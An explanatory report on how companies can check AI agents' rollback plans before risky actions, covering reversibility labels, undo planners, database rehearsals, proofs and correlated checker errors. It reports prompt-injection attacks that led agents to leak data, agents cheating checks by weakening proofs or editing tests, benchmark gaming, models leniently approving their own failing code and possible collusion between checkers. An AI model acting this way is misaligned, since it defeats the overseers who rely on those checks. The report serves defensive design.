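Knight would have done better to disconnect the system from the market before trying to repair it. The SEC found that the firm had no clear guidance on when to do this, and that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight couldn't undo the trades once they had gone through. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost money on these positions.

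Abdelwahab argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. Exceptions include Knight's staff, who kept experimenting on a live trading system, and the agent in the July 2026 incident, which stopped and reported its mistake.

### Recovery code in ordinary software

Recovery code is often faulty even when experienced engineers write it. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied failures in widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. They traced most of the catastrophic failures to code that mishandled an error the software had already detected. Some of this code did nothing, or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. Everyday use rarely tests recovery code, including an undo that an agent writes for a single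 change.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* that many upgrade failures occur because the old and new versions of a program interpret the same data differently. A rollback can cause the same conflict, because the old version may have to read data that the new version wrote.

Practicing recovery can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

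There is less evidence about how well agents recover from errors they notice. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error from the system's state. These results make agents look worse at recovering than they are, because a study of failed runs leaves out any in which recovery worked.

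## What can be checked before the action runs?

Before allowing an action, a company can examine the agent's rollback plan to see whether it would work. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Declared label | Someone has classed this kind of action as recoverable |
| Derived undo sequence | A written set of rules contains an undo for every step |
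| Rehearsal | The rollback worked on one copy of the data |
| Proof | The rollback works in every state that a formal description allows |

A company can build any of these into a gate, which is a rule or program that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

### Declared labels

Waghmare and Sufi designed their five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), for such a gate. With AI assistance, they drafted a registry that classifies 536 tools. Before an agent calls a tool, the gate looks up the tool's class. It refers calls in R2 to R4 to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to the company's existing rules. By default, it treats an unknown tool as R4, whereas RAC would treat the tool as having no side effects.

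Many tools already carry simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol lets developers flag a tool as read-only, as destructive or as able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these flags into classes for 481 tools, and 118 differed from the registry. The flags can't express compensation, so none of the 13 comparable R2 tools matched. A gate based on the flags would also have let through 20 tools for which the registry requires approval. Developers had flagged ten of these as read-only, but the registry lists them as irreversible.

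The registry isn't a reliable standard either. In Sufi's AI-assisted review, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. The ratings matched for 58 of 68 tools that the draft put in R0 or R4, but for 17 of 80 in the three classes in between. Rollback plans matter most in those middle classes, because R0 actions don't need to be undone and R4 actions can't be. The AI suggestions also contained errors. For example, one put a browser search tool in R0 because it missed an option that sends the output to a file.

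#### Testing the gate on recorded attacks

To test the gate, Waghmare and Sufi went through 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the calls at which it would have required approval. In 949 of these runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of those to a particular action. The gate would have paused that action in all 29. A simple rule that requires approval before every write would have paused it in 18.

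The difference of 11 comes entirely from fetching web pages. Fetching a page changes nothing, so the read/write rule allows it. But a web address can contain information, so an agent that fetches a page may be sending data to whoever runs the site. Once an agent has read any data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The list was empty in this test, so every web address counted as a possible leak.

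When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, their gate caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. So the extra protection in these runs came from how the gate classified web visits, not from the finer distinctions among the five classes. That protection added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

The test was about attacks, but the gate could also help with an agent's own mistakes. In the customer example, it would stop the agent before it dropped the full-name column without a saved copy, even though the agent saw no risk. If the company arranged for a copy, the gate wouldn't check whether it was complete. It also never examines the undo steps, so it would produce the same result for a correct rollback plan as for the faulty join.

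### Derived undo sequences

*POLAR* checks for a complete undo before it allows an action. It relies on the hand-written rules behind its five levels of reversibility. Each rule has a weight w between 0 and 1 for the author's confidence in it.

| Relation | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| The effect is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
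| Another tool compensates for this one, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up | 0 |
| The tool has an external effect | 0 |

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the database and the record of executed calls, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account.
2. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for a rule that gives an undo for each.
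3. It checks the conditions of those rules against the current state.
4. It scores each undo step and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores.
5. It allows the change if the score is at least 0.80. Otherwise it replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

Suppose an airline's agent is about to change the baggage and the flight on a reservation. The weights here are illustrative. The baggage rule has a weight of 0.99, and its condition holds. The flight rule is a compensation with a weight of 0.95. It has a loss of 0.10 because rebooking the old flight may cost more, so its score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.855, and POLAR allows the change. If the loss were 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would refuse. If the sequence also included emailing the customer a voucher, its score would be 0 whatever the other weights were.

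Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole plan makes sense because one impossible step can make a rollback fail. But this method doesn't account for how small risks add up across steps. A plan with ten steps that each score 0.855 gets the same score as a plan with one such step. If the scores were independent chances of success, all ten steps would work only 21% of the time.

The choice of weights and threshold can also decide whether an undo passes. The 979 sequences that POLAR approved in its main tests had only four different scores, and the lowest was 0.81, just above the threshold. In a separate diagnostic run, 37% of the airline decisions for which POLAR had found a candidate undo passed at a threshold of 0.80, and all of them would have passed at 0.50.

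#### What the tests measured

The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, which made 18 combinations. POLAR raised the average task reward, a score for completing the customer's task correctly, in eight of them. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points. The two models that did best without POLAR lost points in five of their six combinations.

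The losses were largest in the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because its rules classify them as external effects. A customer who asks to return a jacket presumably wants the return even if it can't be reversed.

A gate that simply blocked changes, without looking for a way to undo them, might have helped a weak airline agent as much as POLAR did. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change when the researchers restricted it to exact inverses. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules in the same series of tests.

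Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. POLAR didn't execute the undo sequences it derived, so the tests don't show whether those sequences would have worked.

In the customer example, the result would depend on the rule for splitting names. If its author had specified that the join reverses the split only when every name has two words, POLAR could check the table, find the 3,000 longer names and refuse. If the author had forgotten middle names too, the faulty join could score 1. POLAR's rules are still easier to correct than an agent's improvised plan, because other people can inspect them in advance and each correction applies to every later use of the tool.

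### Searching for an undo with a planner

POLAR needs a rule for every tool it reverses. An older approach needs only a description of what each operation does, and a planning program uses it to work out the undo. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) built an undo tool of this kind for Amazon's cloud. In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, they warned that a few wrong calls could delete a disk volume in production, as later happened to PocketOS.

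An administrator sets a checkpoint, and the tool records the state of the machines, disks and addresses. If the administrator later asks for a rollback, the planner searches for a sequence of operations that leads from the current state back to the checkpoint. The goal comes from a record, so a mistaken belief about the earlier state can't affect the plan.

Reversing the operations one by one often fails on Amazon's cloud. For example, if a new scaling rule has started extra machines, shutting them down doesn't help while the rule is in force, because the rule will start new ones. Undoing one operation can also take several steps. Terminating a machine also removes its internet address, so the planner has to undelete the machine, start it and reattach the address. Undeleting works because the tool only marks things as deleted until the administrator commits.

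The planner can also run before anything has gone wrong. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, check an operation as follows:

1. Take each relevant state in which someone might run the operation.
2. Work out the states that could result, including those after a failure.
3. For each result, ask the planner for a way back to the starting state.
4. If it finds none, report that the operation isn't undoable and explain why.

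The user first chooses which properties a rollback must restore, because some, such as a machine's creation time, cannot be restored. For one such choice, Weber and colleagues checked a model with 35 actions by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds.

They described a positive result as a formal guarantee. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba, Weber and colleagues withdrew part of that claim, because the earlier checker skipped some states to save time and so a positive result wasn't certain. Their replacement treats the unknown starting states together and produces undo plans that branch on observations. In one example, a satellite's operator switches off an instrument. Switching it on again loses its calibration, and the recalibration steps depend on where the satellite is pointing, so the plan has a branch for each direction. The method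 can also identify a set of states in which an undo works, which is the kind of condition a rollback plan should include. It was too slow in some of the domains they tried.

Weber and colleagues' checkpoints record that a disk exists and what it is attached to, but not its data. So the tool could restore the company's database server, but not the middle names in its database.

### Rehearsal

In a rehearsal, a program runs the action and then its rollback on a copy of the data, and compares the result with the starting state, so the check doesn't rely on a description of the action.

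The result depends heavily on the data. A model that invents a test database, as in GoEx, may fill it with simple names such as "John Smith". The table shows how likely different rehearsals are to reveal the fault if the program compares every row it uses.

| Data in the rehearsal | Chance of finding a damaged name |
|---|---|
| Ten invented two-word names | 0% |
| Ten random customers | 26% |
| 100 random customers | 95% |
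| Full copy of the table | 100% |

A sample of 100 does well here only because 3% of the customers have longer names. If only 30 of the 100,000 customers did, the sample would include one about 3% of the time. Comparing against the full copy finds every damaged name in both cases, even if whoever writes the comparison hasn't thought of middle names.

The same copy is useful for testing the other requirements of a correct rollback:

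- **Interruptions:** Stop the action after each step, and also halfway through filling the columns, and then run the rollback.
- **Repeated runs:** Run the rollback a second time and check that nothing more changes.
- **Later work:** Correct a few names between the action and the rollback. The result should match the starting table plus those corrections.

The acting agent shouldn't choose where the rehearsal takes place, since it may mistake a live database for a disposable one, as in the July 2026 accident. A separate program can create the copy and give the agent credentials that work only there.

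#### Database branches

Some databases can create a branch, a copy that users can change independently and that shares all unchanged data with the original. In an example from *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), an agent creates a branch and adds a column for loyalty tiers to a customer table. It then creates a second branch from the first and fills the column there, but tests show that nearly every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent tries again from the first branch with different thresholds and merges the result once the tests pass. The failed attempt needs no rollback plan, since the agent can delete the second branch.

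Ang and colleagues found a trade-off between two leading systems. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system completed all five test workloads within two hours.

However, these workloads were much heavier than a rehearsal. One used 1,000 parallel workers, while a rehearsal needs only a few branches, so taking a minute to create a branch would often be acceptable. Other restrictions could matter more. PostgreSQL's fast cloning requires everyone to disconnect from the original database while it runs, which is impractical on a busy system. Of the systems Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt had full built-in support for comparing and merging branches, so users of the others may have to write their own comparison.

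*BranchBench* excludes other users by design, but their changes can cause problems even after a successful rehearsal. While the agent works on its branch, a customer may correct a name in the live table. If the company merges the branch, it has to combine both sets of changes. If it discards the branch and runs the action again on the live table, that table may contain names that weren't in the rehearsal.

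A rehearsal on a private copy of a PostgreSQL table also won't reveal that dropping the column locks other people out of the live table, or that the agent lacks permission to restore it.

#### What a database copy leaves out

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, call database branching "necessary but not sufficient" because agents also work with files, running programs and outside services. Suppose an agent's Python program has loaded a description of the table into memory. If the agent switches to a different branch of the database without restarting the program, the description may be out of date. The rehearsal could then fail, or succeed, for reasons that don't apply to the live system.

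They propose saving the programs, files and database together. In early tests, their tool saved one gigabyte of memory and files in about 1.5 seconds, compared with 8.8 seconds for an existing tool. If an outside service doesn't offer versions, they suggest replaying its earlier responses or using a model of the service.

In the customer example, a rehearsal on a copy of the database would still send 2,000 real emails unless the company also replaced the email service with a stand-in that only records messages. The stand-in would show how many emails the agent sends and to whom, but not what customers do after reading them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible effects before enabling a change and applying stricter controls to them.

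Some systems first try an action in a simulation, but the simulation may test something quite different from the rollback. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, which tries an agent's proposed repair on stand-ins for a company's services. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements, and GuardedAct estimates how the repair would affect speed, errors and traffic elsewhere. Splitting customer names probably wouldn't affect any of these.

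*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system for responding to cyberattacks in which the agent must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The system runs the proposed command in a simulated copy of the network to predict problems, such as cutting off the only working server that looks up internet addresses. An operator can start the reversal script with one click, so it would make sense to run the script in the simulation too and check that the network returns to its earlier state.

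### Proof

A rehearsal on a full copy tests all the names now in the table, while a proof can cover every possible name. Even an untrusted agent can write this proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula used this idea in 1997 for proof-carrying code. The recipient of an untrusted program sets a safety policy, and the program's author must supply a proof that the program follows it. A small checker on the recipient's side verifies each step. The recipient has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the author.

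Here is how this could work for the customer table. The rollback is correct if, for every name n,

join(split(n)) = n.

An agent that assumes all names have two words might try to prove this by writing n as a first word a, a space and a last word b. Then split(n) gives (a, b), and joining these with a space gives n again. The checker would reject the first step, because nothing in the statement guarantees that n has only two words. No valid proof exists, since the statement is false for "Ana María López".

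The agent could prove a weaker statement: if n consists of exactly two words with one space between them, then join(split(n)) = n. The same steps are now valid because the assumption is an explicit condition. The company's gate can test that condition on the table before the split and block the action if any value fails.

#### Who writes the statement?

This works only if the agent can't choose what it has to prove. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which has AI agents write programs together with proofs about them, assumes that an agent may cheat to get a passing result. The agent might weaken the statement until it is trivial, insert a placeholder that makes an unfinished proof pass, or edit the tests. The system therefore locks the statement against changes by the agent after a review. But the protective tools run under the agents' own operating-system account, so an agent that tried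 to disable them might succeed.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) has a separate program write the statement and applies proofs to each tool call an agent makes. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher.

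A program called the Airlock controls the agent's access to its tools. Before each call, it uses the contract and a formal description of the tool to work out which statement the agent has to prove. It makes the call only if the agent supplies a valid proof. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, or to send the passport to another address because a planted message told it to, the required statement is false, so no proof passes. The Airlock blocks both calls without having to detect that the hotel pays a commission or that the message was planted.

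A company could protect its customer table with a similar clause requiring every original full name to exist either in the table or in a copy that the agent can't change. The agent could then drop the old column only after someone had made the copy, even if the agent judged the copy unnecessary. Nobody would have to prove anything about how names work, because the clause requires the original names to be saved rather than reconstructed.

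Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI to remove most of the effort of writing proofs. They still consider writing a contract that captures what people want a substantial task, and they note that enforcement can't fix a contract that fails to do so. For example, a clause that protected only first and last names would let the agent drop middle names.

#### Small checkers and business rules

Even a small checker can contain bugs. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and decides whether the kernel may run certain outside programs. An error in the checker could compromise the whole computer, so the researchers verified the checker itself using the proof language Lean. The checker has 50 rules, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Users still have to trust some of the software around it, including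 the program that translates the verified design into C code.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant for agents that work with confidential data. The agent attaches a short certificate to each action, and the recipient can check it without repeating the agent's work or seeing all the private data behind it.

Data engineers have also borrowed the arrangement without the formal proofs. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025), an agent repairs a broken data pipeline, a series of programs that turn source tables into new ones. The agent works on a branch, and a function written by the data's owner determines whether the branch may merge with the live data. Some models failed to make the repair, but the live data was not damaged. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated fault and doesn't report how often bad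 repairs pass the check.

Such a function is easier to write than a formal policy, but it catches only the errors its author thought to test for. A function that checked only for a first and a last name would again pass the faulty split.

#### When the description is wrong

Like the reversibility theorems from AI planning, these proofs depend on an accurate description of the software. *PerMIT* (2026), which includes proofs about a system that protects agents' stored memories, acknowledges that its checker verifies the formal statements but not that a deployed system matches them.

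A rehearsal can be a stronger check than a proof when the proof makes a wrong assumption about the database. For example, a proof might assume that ROLLBACK restores a dropped column, as it does in PostgreSQL. If the company uses MySQL, a rehearsal on a copy of its database would show that the column doesn't come back. But a rehearsal tests only the data in the copy, so one run on Monday can't include a three-word name that a new customer enters on Tuesday.

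## What if the plan and its checker are wrong together?

A person or program has to choose the data for a rehearsal, write the statement to prove, or write the rules for a gate. If that person or program also assumes that every name has two words, the check may pass the faulty join. The value of a check therefore depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the plan.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

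Damage remains when the action is wrong, its rollback fails and the checker misses both faults. The share of actions left unrecovered is:

P(action wrong) × P(rollback wrong, given that the action was wrong) × P(checker misses both, given that both were wrong)

The two "givens" matter because a company may know how often its rollback plans fail in general, but the formula uses the failure rate among wrong actions. These rates are the same only if plan failures are independent of whether the action was wrong.

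Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 10,000 actions and get 200 wrong. If 5% of rollbacks fail, regardless of what went wrong with the action, 10 of the 200 rollbacks will fail. A checker that misses 10% of those failures leaves one undetected.

Now suppose half of the 200 wrong actions rest on a false assumption that their rollback plans share. All 100 of those rollbacks fail, as do 5% of the other 100. The checker often makes the same assumption, so it misses 70% of the shared errors but still only 10% of the others.

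| | Independent errors | Half rest on a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 200 | 200 |
| Rollback also fails | 10 | 105 |
| Checker misses both | 1 | About 70 |

Testing the checker on plans with randomly planted errors wouldn't reveal the problem. The checker would catch 90% of those errors, so the company might expect it to miss only about 10 of the 105 cases. Making the checker better at finding random errors wouldn't help much either, since nearly all the remaining cases come from the shared belief.

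Most real pairs of checkers fall somewhere between full independence and identical errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. That rises to 5% if the weaker checker makes every mistake the better one makes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, it is 2.1%, about four times the rate for independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of different language models.

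### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before being run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

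About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing, because compilers and tests catch random slips. If the same is true of rollback plans, plans that pass a quick rehearsal will contain fewer errors overall, but the checker will share a larger proportion of them.

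Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had cautioned that the experiment covered one small program and didn't show that the method was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to AI agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared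 in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173. The worst groups failed 419 times, probably because two members shared the geometric mistake and outvoted the third.

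Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). A majority vote of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model, even asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. So a company gains little by telling the acting agent's model to "think like a skeptical reviewer".

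They also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The true difference may be smaller, because they ran about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and that alone raises their measure of overlap. The finding still matters for rollback, because three-word names are also an edge case.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Similar results come from tasks other than programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of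 the items.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because everyone tends to be wrong when something unlikely happens.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models make more independent checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than weaker models' programs did. Both may be right, because the first result concerns choosing the same wrong answer and the second concerns failing the same tests. Neither study measured errors in rollback plans.

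Choosing a checker from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families, using programs that read each model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a claim as true. With one kind of program, mixing families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

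A less accurate checker can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation, because both terms of the formula contain the checkers' error rates. A company should therefore compare the share of errors that both checkers in each pair miss. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, a much larger difference than mixing families made.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the company separately asks two models whether "the join restores every name" is true and whether "the join damages at least one name" is true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues tested this method and, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. But if both models assume every name has two words, they will accept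 the first statement and reject the second. Their answers will be consistent but wrong, so this method can't catch the error.

A company can't easily measure rare shared failures either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Even for a more modest target, such as 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 ends unrecovered, a company would need to observe about 30,000 actions with no unrecovered cases. Engineers can instead plant traps, such as tables with a few long names, and count how often both the plan and the checker miss them. This tests only for mistaken assumptions that the engineers have thought of.

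### When a model checks its own work

A plan and its check are likely to share the most errors when one model produces both, as with GoEx's self-written tests. The model may repeat its misunderstanding in the check and may also judge its own work too leniently.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines whether models judge their own work leniently on questions that a program could settle, such as whether code passes a given test. Most models were more likely to pass failing code if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although it was the most accurate judge overall. For several other models, the difference was small or absent. In another test, a panel of five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

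The GPT-5 result doesn't necessarily show favoritism. A strong model's code may fail mainly when the model has misunderstood the problem, and the model may then misunderstand the problem again when it judges the code.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared. A model judging code in a new conversation would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions when it appeared as their own work.

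Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself, and more time to reason didn't consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the action. Developers who test a checker on a fixed set of examples from other sources may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own plans. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that an easy way to improve the check is to start a new conversation and present the plan as user input. This removes a source of leniency, but a model that treats names as having two words will probably still do so in the new conversation.

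### Reviewers with the same documents

Checkers can also share a mistake because they read the same source. Suppose the company's database manual wrongly describes the full-name column as "first name and last name". If the acting agent, a checker from another company and a human reviewer all read this description, they may all reason well and still approve the join.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that more reviewers can examine a program more thoroughly without adding evidence that its requirements are right or that its assumptions fit the real world. Reviewers who all rely on the same incomplete documents can all miss the same omission. Krentsel and colleagues want outside evidence, including the judgment of the people who will use the system and observations of how it behaves once running.

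*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) calculates the effect using a standard method from safety engineering, which divides an agent's failures into those with a cause that affects every agent and those that occur separately. Suppose a gate uses three checkers, each of which misses 10% of bad plans, and blocks an action if any of them objects. If the misses are independent, all three miss a bad plan 0.1% of the time. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as the manual, all three miss it about 5% of the time. Adding more checkers can't reduce this below 5%.

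The program that combines the verdicts can fail too. In a test by Tunctürk and colleagues, three models extracted safety warnings from web pages, and a majority vote decided the result. The vote was wrong only once, when a service error made one model's call fail and another model left out a warning. A gate should therefore block an action when a checker doesn't respond, rather than count the missing response as approval.

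### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

A team can miss an error even if some of its members could have found it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, the difference was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models.

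The teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, which suggests that each agent treated overall safety as someone else's job. The link was weaker for news recommendations. Reviews by colleagues or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it.

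The experiments are only indirect evidence about rollback plans, because all the agents in a team used the same Claude model and the scores measured how the agents balanced two goals, not whether they found errors. But the results suggest that adding a checker could make the acting agent less careful, which would raise the first factor in the formula. To guard against this, a company could make one checker responsible for the whole result, a table that matches the original after the rollback, instead of having several checkers each approve one step.

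### Three meanings of collusion

People sometimes describe a plan and a checker that fail together as colluding. The word can refer to three different problems.

| Problem | With the customer table | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental agreement | The agent and the checker both assume that names have two words | Evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption |
| A plan shaped to satisfy the checker | The agent revises the join until it works for the ten names in the test | Test data that the agent hasn't seen |
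| Deliberate coordination | The checker finds the damaged names and approves the plan anyway | Rewards for proof of a fault |

Most of the evidence so far concerns accidental agreement. It requires no motive and no communication between the plan's author and the checker.

#### A plan shaped to satisfy the checker

An agent can exploit a weak check without intending to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's version regenerated them when needed instead of storing them. It ran about six times as fast and passed every test, but it would have lost any real customer's data.

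The same could happen with a rollback plan if the agent may revise it after each failed rehearsal. The first rehearsal restores "Ana López" instead of "Ana María López", so the agent adds a rule for Ana. After a few rounds, the plan works for all ten test names but hardly any other long names. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final test on data withheld from the agent during development.

Special rules are less of a problem if the rehearsal uses the whole table. An agent that adds the right rule for each of the 3,000 long names, identified by customer number, has in effect saved the missing words, so the plan works for every name in that copy of the table.

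#### Deliberate coordination

Coordination is deliberate only if the checker recognizes the fault and hides it. Khullar and colleagues mention the concern that copies of a capable model might intentionally cover for each other, but they think their own results probably have a different cause, though the consequences are similar.

Accountants have long faced this problem with people. Under segregation of duties, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it or reconcile the accounts afterwards. A dishonest employee then needs a partner, and some find one. COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations, lists collusion among the inherent limits of internal control in its widely used framework. The *Report to the Nations*, a study of workplace fraud published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, has repeatedly found that frauds by several people cause larger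 typical losses than frauds by one.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole models an owner who employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easier than the worker admits, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. The worker may pay the supervisor to keep quiet. If secrecy is worth $100 to the worker, the worker will offer up to $100 for it, so the owner has to pay the supervisor at least $100 for the proof. This prevents the secret deal but makes honest supervision more expensive.

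AI agents can have a common interest without bribes. If a company scores both the acting agent and the checker on the number of changes completed, an objection lowers both their scores. The company could reward the checker for finding faults instead, but the checker might then invent them. Tirole's assumption about proof suggests that the company could give the checker credit only for faults that someone else can reproduce, such as the rollback restoring a particular customer's name incorrectly.

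### What makes a check independent

Four conditions make shared failures less likely. Each one addresses a different cause.

**A different model** is less likely to repeat errors peculiar to the acting agent's model or to judge that model's work leniently. Mixing model families reduced shared errors only slightly in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, so the checker's accuracy may matter more than who made it. The company has to pay for a second model and may have to send customer data to a second supplier. If the new checker is less accurate, it will miss more bad plans or block more good ones.

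**Different evidence** addresses false beliefs about the data, including those that come from a faulty manual. The checker should look at the customer table itself, not just the agent's summary. Even the acting agent's own model might reject the join if it were told that 3,000 names have more than two words. But someone has to think of asking for that count. A rehearsal on the full table removes that need, though it takes computing time and storage and widens access to personal data.

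Separate credentials stop the acting agent from altering the copy, the test or the verdict, whether by accident or on purpose. They also let the checker read records that the agent can't change. However, the company has to manage extra accounts, and an attacker who takes over a checker with broad access could read a lot of data. Separate credentials also don't correct a false belief. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the program may inherit the same omissions, and advise operators to add independent measurements.

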